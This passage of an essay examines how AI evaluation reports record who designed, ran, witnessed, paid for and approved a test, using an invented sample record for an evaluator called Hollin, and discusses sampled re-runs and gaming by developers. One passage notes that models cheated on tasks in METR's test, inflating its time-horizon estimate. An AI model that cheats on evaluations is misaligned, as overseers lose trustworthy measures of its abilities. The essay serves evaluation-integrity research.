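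The checklist draws on 25 earlier papers. *Audit Cards* also scores 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on a scale from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The reports averaged 1.25 for the scope of the evaluation and 1.15 for its methods, but only 0.35 for access and resources. They averaged 0.15 for integrity, which covers how the developer chose and paid the auditors and what conflicts of interest the auditors had. Only seven reports described the auditors' resources. Only three had anything on integrity, and those three mostly described contracts with the people who took the test for comparison with the model.

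These scores measure disclosure, so a report could earn full marks for stating that nobody had reviewed it. The reports are also fairly old, and METR's more recent ones give much more detail about access and redactions, so the average score may have risen.

Evaluators had little official reason to disclose more. Of the 21 laws, policies and other governance documents in the same survey, eight required or recommended disclosure about integrity and only two about access and resources.

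McCaslin and colleagues address how to report a test when the details could help somebody make a weapon, which the other formats mostly leave to the evaluator's judgement. They recommend that the developer show the details to an outside body, such as a government institute, and print that body's statement in the report. They call this an attestation, but it involves no signed hardware report. Under the grades of execution, it would be a records review unless the outside body also ran or watched the test.

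Evaluators often adjust their prompts over several runs, for example because the model misunderstood the task. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that they document each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Readers could then see that a published score came from, say, the sixth attempt at a prompt, and what results the five discarded runs produced.

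In its playbook, OpenAI asks evaluators to report the number of attempts and retries, which safeguards were active, and how any cheating by the model affected the score. It cites METR's test of GPT-5.4, in which the estimated time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 once METR stopped counting successes that came from cheating. The glossary distinguishes an evaluation, meaning a particular test, from an assessment, which can also draw on documents and interviews. But OpenAI doesn't ask evaluators to state who ran the test, who paid for it or who approved the report. It had good reason to ask about approval, since it has itself approved several of METR's publications.

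### Why "third party" is too coarse a label

Batzner and colleagues' database comes closest to recording who ran an evaluation. Each record covers one run and has an "evaluator_relationship" field, which is "first_party" if the developer ran the evaluation, "third_party" if an independent party did, and "self" if the people submitting the record did.

"Self" overlaps with the other two values. For example, a university team that tests a model and uploads the result is independent of the developer and is also the submitter. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for presenting evaluation results to readers, uses "collaborative" as the third value instead. Both papers date from June 2026, so anyone who relies on this field should check which version of the schema a record follows. "Collaborative" is ambiguous because it could describe a test that the evaluator watched, one run by paid consultants,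 or one in which a developer and an evaluator each ran half of the tasks.

The label "third party" fits METR both when it ran its own tasks on GPT-5.6 Sol and when it read OpenAI's transcripts for gpt-oss. It fits Singapore's institute, which ran the July 2025 agent tests, and Kenya's, which wrote some of the tasks and labelled the answers. It would also fit Epoch AI's runs of FrontierMath, although OpenAI paid for that benchmark and had most of the solutions.

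A record might cover six roles: designing, executing, witnessing, scoring, paying and approving publication. If either the developer or an outsider can fill each role, there are 64 possible arrangements, too many to distinguish with a three-value label.

Readers also learn little from the label about why two scores disagree. Batzner and colleagues note that LLaMA 65B scored both 63.7 and 48.8 on the same knowledge test because the evaluators used different harnesses. Their database keeps both scores, and both could be labeled "third_party".

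A commenter in EvalEval's *Review summary*, which collects comments on version 0.2.2 of the schema, asked what to enter when the same company made the model, the benchmark and the evaluation. The commenter suggested a better format, which would name the evaluator, the dataset's creator, the model's creator and the contributor. A computer could then work out the label by comparing the names. But a record that named only Faculty as the evaluator of Claude wouldn't show that Faculty's owner, Accenture, earns money from Claude projects. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends that evaluators disclose their relationship with the developer, and records need that disclosure alongside the names.

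Labels are still useful for searching a large database. *Evaluation Cards* includes a warning for any score that only the developer has reported. A second marker is meant to show whether more than one party reported the score, but its formula counts records, so two records from the same developer would trigger it. Counting distinct reporter names instead would avoid this.

### A sample record

In the sample record below, an invented evaluator, Hollin, tests a model from an invented developer, Larch, on the 200 hacking tasks from the earlier example. The separate lines for who executed the run and who witnessed it are modeled on the signature lines in product test reports, and the phrase "as received" comes from the rules for testing laboratories.

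| Entry | Content | What backs it |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Larch 2 solved 122 of 200 tasks (61%), with one attempt per task | Saved outputs, which another evaluator can rescore |
| Designed by | A university group wrote the tasks; Hollin chose the settings | The group's dated publication; Hollin's word for the settings |
| Executed by | Hollin, through Larch's API; Hollin received the raw outputs first | Larch's usage log for Hollin's account |
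| Witnessed by | Nobody | Hollin's word |
| Scored by | Hollin's software; two of its staff checked 30 answers | Saved outputs and published scoring code |
| Paid by | Hollin's donors paid its staff; Larch gave free access worth $20,000 | A statement that both signed |
| Publication approved by | Hollin; Larch could remove confidential details and removed one paragraph | A statement that both signed |
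| Model version | Larch 2, build 0902, as received, with safety filters off | Larch's signed statement |
| Harness | Hollin's harness, version 3.2, with up to 2 million tokens per task | Published code |
| Time | 14 September 2026, 09:10 to 17:45 UTC | Larch's usage log |
| Log hash | Begins 7c1e90; Hollin published the full hash that evening | Anyone with the log can recalculate it |
| Excluded runs | Three trial runs of 10 tasks each, and one run that failed after 35 tasks | Larch's usage log, which shows 265 attempts in total |
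| Taken on trust | That Larch supplied the build it named, and that customers get the same one | Nothing |

The third column matters as much as the second. If Hollin simply declares that nobody watched the run, readers have only its word.

A digital signature proves that the holder of a particular key approved a statement and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the statement is true. The payment entry is more convincing because both companies signed it, and Larch would probably object if Hollin exaggerated Larch's control over the report. Two signatures are weaker evidence when both companies would like to hide the same thing, such as a promise of future work.

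Logs can show what happened during the run. The hash lets a reader detect any change made to the log after Hollin published the hash, but it would still match if Hollin had invented the whole log beforehand. Larch's usage log is better evidence that the run happened because Hollin doesn't control it. Readers can also use it to check for unreported runs. The 200 counted attempts, the 30 trial attempts and the 35 from the failed run total 265. If Larch's log showed 465, Hollin would have to explain the other 200.

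A second evaluator could test the score by running the 200 tasks again. If the new score was close to 61%, readers could be more confident that Hollin hadn't inflated its result. But a re-run wouldn't show who paid for the first test or whether Larch removed a paragraph, so readers would still need the other evidence. It also requires the same model, which may no longer be available.

A secure enclave could strengthen the entries for the harness and the model version, but Hollin would still have to trust Larch about what customers get.

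### The same score from a witnessed run and a records review

Now suppose Larch runs the tasks, and Hollin either watches or reads the records afterwards. The 61% result, the model version and Larch's right to remove confidential details stay the same, but most other entries change.

| Entry | Witnessed run | Records review |
|---|---|---|
| Designed by | The university group (tasks) and Hollin (settings) | The university group (tasks) and Larch (settings) |
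| Executed by | A Larch engineer, on Larch's computers | A Larch engineer, three weeks before the review |
| Witnessed by | Two Hollin staff, present for the whole run | Nobody from outside Larch |
| Scored by | Larch's software; Hollin rescored all 200 answers from its own copy | Larch's software; Hollin rescored the 200 answers that Larch sent |
| Paid by | Hollin's donors paid its staff; Larch paid for the computing | Hollin's donors paid its staff; Larch paid for the computing |
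| Harness | Larch's; Hollin read the configuration but not all the code | Larch's; Hollin read a description |
| Time | 14 September 2026, 09:10 to 17:45 UTC | Run on 24 August 2026; review from 14 to 18 September |
| Log hash | Hollin calculated it before leaving the building | Hollin calculated it on 14 September, 21 days after the run |
| Excluded runs | None that day; Larch declares two rehearsals | Larch declares none |
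| Also taken on trust | That Larch disclosed every rehearsal, and that the harness followed its configuration | That the log is genuine and complete, and that Larch didn't choose the best of several runs |

The hash is much less useful in the records review. It shows that nobody changed the log after 14 September, but Larch had three weeks to change it before then. Larch could easily have fixed this by publishing the hash on the day of the run, even if it kept the log secret.

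The entry for excluded runs also has different support in the two records. In the first, Hollin lists its own failed runs, and the number matches Larch's usage log. In the records review, "none" is only Larch's statement about itself. Hollin could ask for a second source, such as Larch's computing bills, much as METR compared OpenAI's transcripts with the agents' message board.

Larch could advertise all three results as "61% in a third-party evaluation". More accurate headlines would be "Hollin measured 61%", "Hollin watched Larch measure 61%" and "Hollin checked Larch's records of a 61% score".

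### Re-running 2% of submissions

*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, September 2026) proposes a way to check many records. Organisations would evaluate their own systems and submit the results to a shared pool, with the settings, the uncertainty of each score and the random seeds (numbers that fix the random choices in a run). Independent evaluators would review all submissions on paper and repeat 2% of them from the recorded settings. A repeat result outside the original confidence interval would lead to an investigation, and a governing body would settle any dispute.

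Suppose 10 of 500 submissions are false. If the organisers choose a 2% sample, or 10 submissions, at random, the chance of missing every false one is 490/500 × 489/499 × … × 481/491, or about 82%. The sample therefore includes at least one false submission about 18% of the time. To raise that to 95%, the organisers would have to repeat about 130 submissions, roughly a quarter of the total.

Raza and colleagues want the sample to include every submitting organisation at least once per cycle. Most of the remaining places would go to submissions with scores close to one of the framework's safety limits, so the sample would not be purely random. For example, an AI agent with an unsafe-action rate of 20% or more gets the lowest safety rating, so a submission reporting 19% would be a likely choice.

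The first rule works well against an organisation that makes few submissions, many of them false. If an organisation made 20 submissions and 10 are false, re-running one at random has a 50% chance of picking a false one. If it made 200 submissions and 10 are false, the chance is only 5%. The rule also conflicts with the 2% figure when more than ten organisations take part, because that figure allows only ten re-runs.

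The second rule makes sense because a company has the most to gain from cheating when its true result is just over a limit. But a company that knows the rule could report an unsafe-action rate of 5% instead of 19%, making a re-run less likely.

A re-run may not expose a false submission even when the sample includes it. If a company tried ten seeds and reported the best, an evaluator who repeats the run with the same seed may get the same lucky score. If the evaluator uses a new seed, an honest company can look dishonest because both scores vary. In the earlier example of a model with a 60% chance of solving each task, about one honest re-run in six would fall outside the first run's 95% confidence interval. Scores on real benchmarks usually vary less than that, but the organisers would need a wider limit or a second re-run before they accused anybody.

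Even so, sampled re-runs could deter cheating if the consequences were serious enough. A company might not risk its reputation for a slightly better score, even with an 82% chance of not being caught. The proposal is untested. Raza and colleagues acknowledge that it reduces the conflict of interest in self-evaluation but doesn't remove it, because most submissions are never re-run.

### Cost, secrecy and unchecked boxes

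Filling in records takes time away from testing, and *Audit Cards* acknowledges that this burden could be hardest on small organisations. The sample record is short, though, and software could fill in the harness, the time and the hash. Batzner and colleagues already provide converters that turn logs from three common harnesses into records. Somebody still has to write the entries on payment and approval, but an evaluator should already know who paid for its work and who can block its report.

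Cost is a much stronger objection to re-runs. Ten re-runs as expensive as ARC Prize's tests of GPT-6 Astra would cost over $170,000. When a test is too expensive to re-run, an evaluator could rescore the saved answers instead, which would catch altered scores but not invented answers.

Developers may object that records would expose confidential information, and some details need to stay private. ISED suggests different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as government institutes, and for the developer. A public record could therefore give the hash of a log that only an institute may read. The need to hide who started the run is less clear. If a company will not disclose the amount it paid, the record can give a range.

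A detailed record can also make a poor test look better than it is. Hollin might list the time to the minute and publish a valid hash for a test in which half the tasks contain mistakes. A score can look too exact as well. ISED recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations, so the sample record should include one next to the 61%. For 200 tasks, it would run from about 54% to 68%.

Naming a single designer can also mislead. As McCaslin and colleagues point out, OpenAI took the biology benchmark ProtocolQA from the research organisation FutureHouse and changed its multiple-choice questions to open-ended ones. An entry with room for only one designer would be wrong whichever name it contained. Entries need room for several names and a short explanation, and they must allow "unknown" as an answer.

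ISED also warns that rigid reporting could encourage gaming. Larch could set up the whole test on its own computers and have someone from Hollin start it, so that the record lists Hollin as the executor. The sample record makes this harder because it also has entries for who received the raw outputs first and whose harness ran the tasks. Larch could get around those entries too, but it would have to give up more control or lie more.

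The most serious objection to these formats is that people can fill them in without anyone checking the answers. The Every Eval Ever database's software checks submitted records for missing fields, wrong formats, missing files and duplicates, but a developer that described its own test as "third_party" could still pass.

*Audit Cards* compares this to fraud in other fields, which rely on formal scrutiny and sometimes on the courts. Detailed records help with both because they contain claims that somebody can disprove. Hollin can object if a record wrongly names it as the executor of a test, but nobody in particular can object to "independently evaluated". Batzner and colleagues also don't allow edits to a record once the database has accepted it. Contributors have to publish a correction or a retraction, so a false entry stays visible.

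This works only if someone with the right information reads the record. Hollin might never see an obscure database entry, and Larch's engineers might be afraid to report a missing run. A useful first step would be to check the few entries that outsiders can verify easily and without access to the model, by asking the named evaluator to confirm its role and comparing the number of runs with a usage log.
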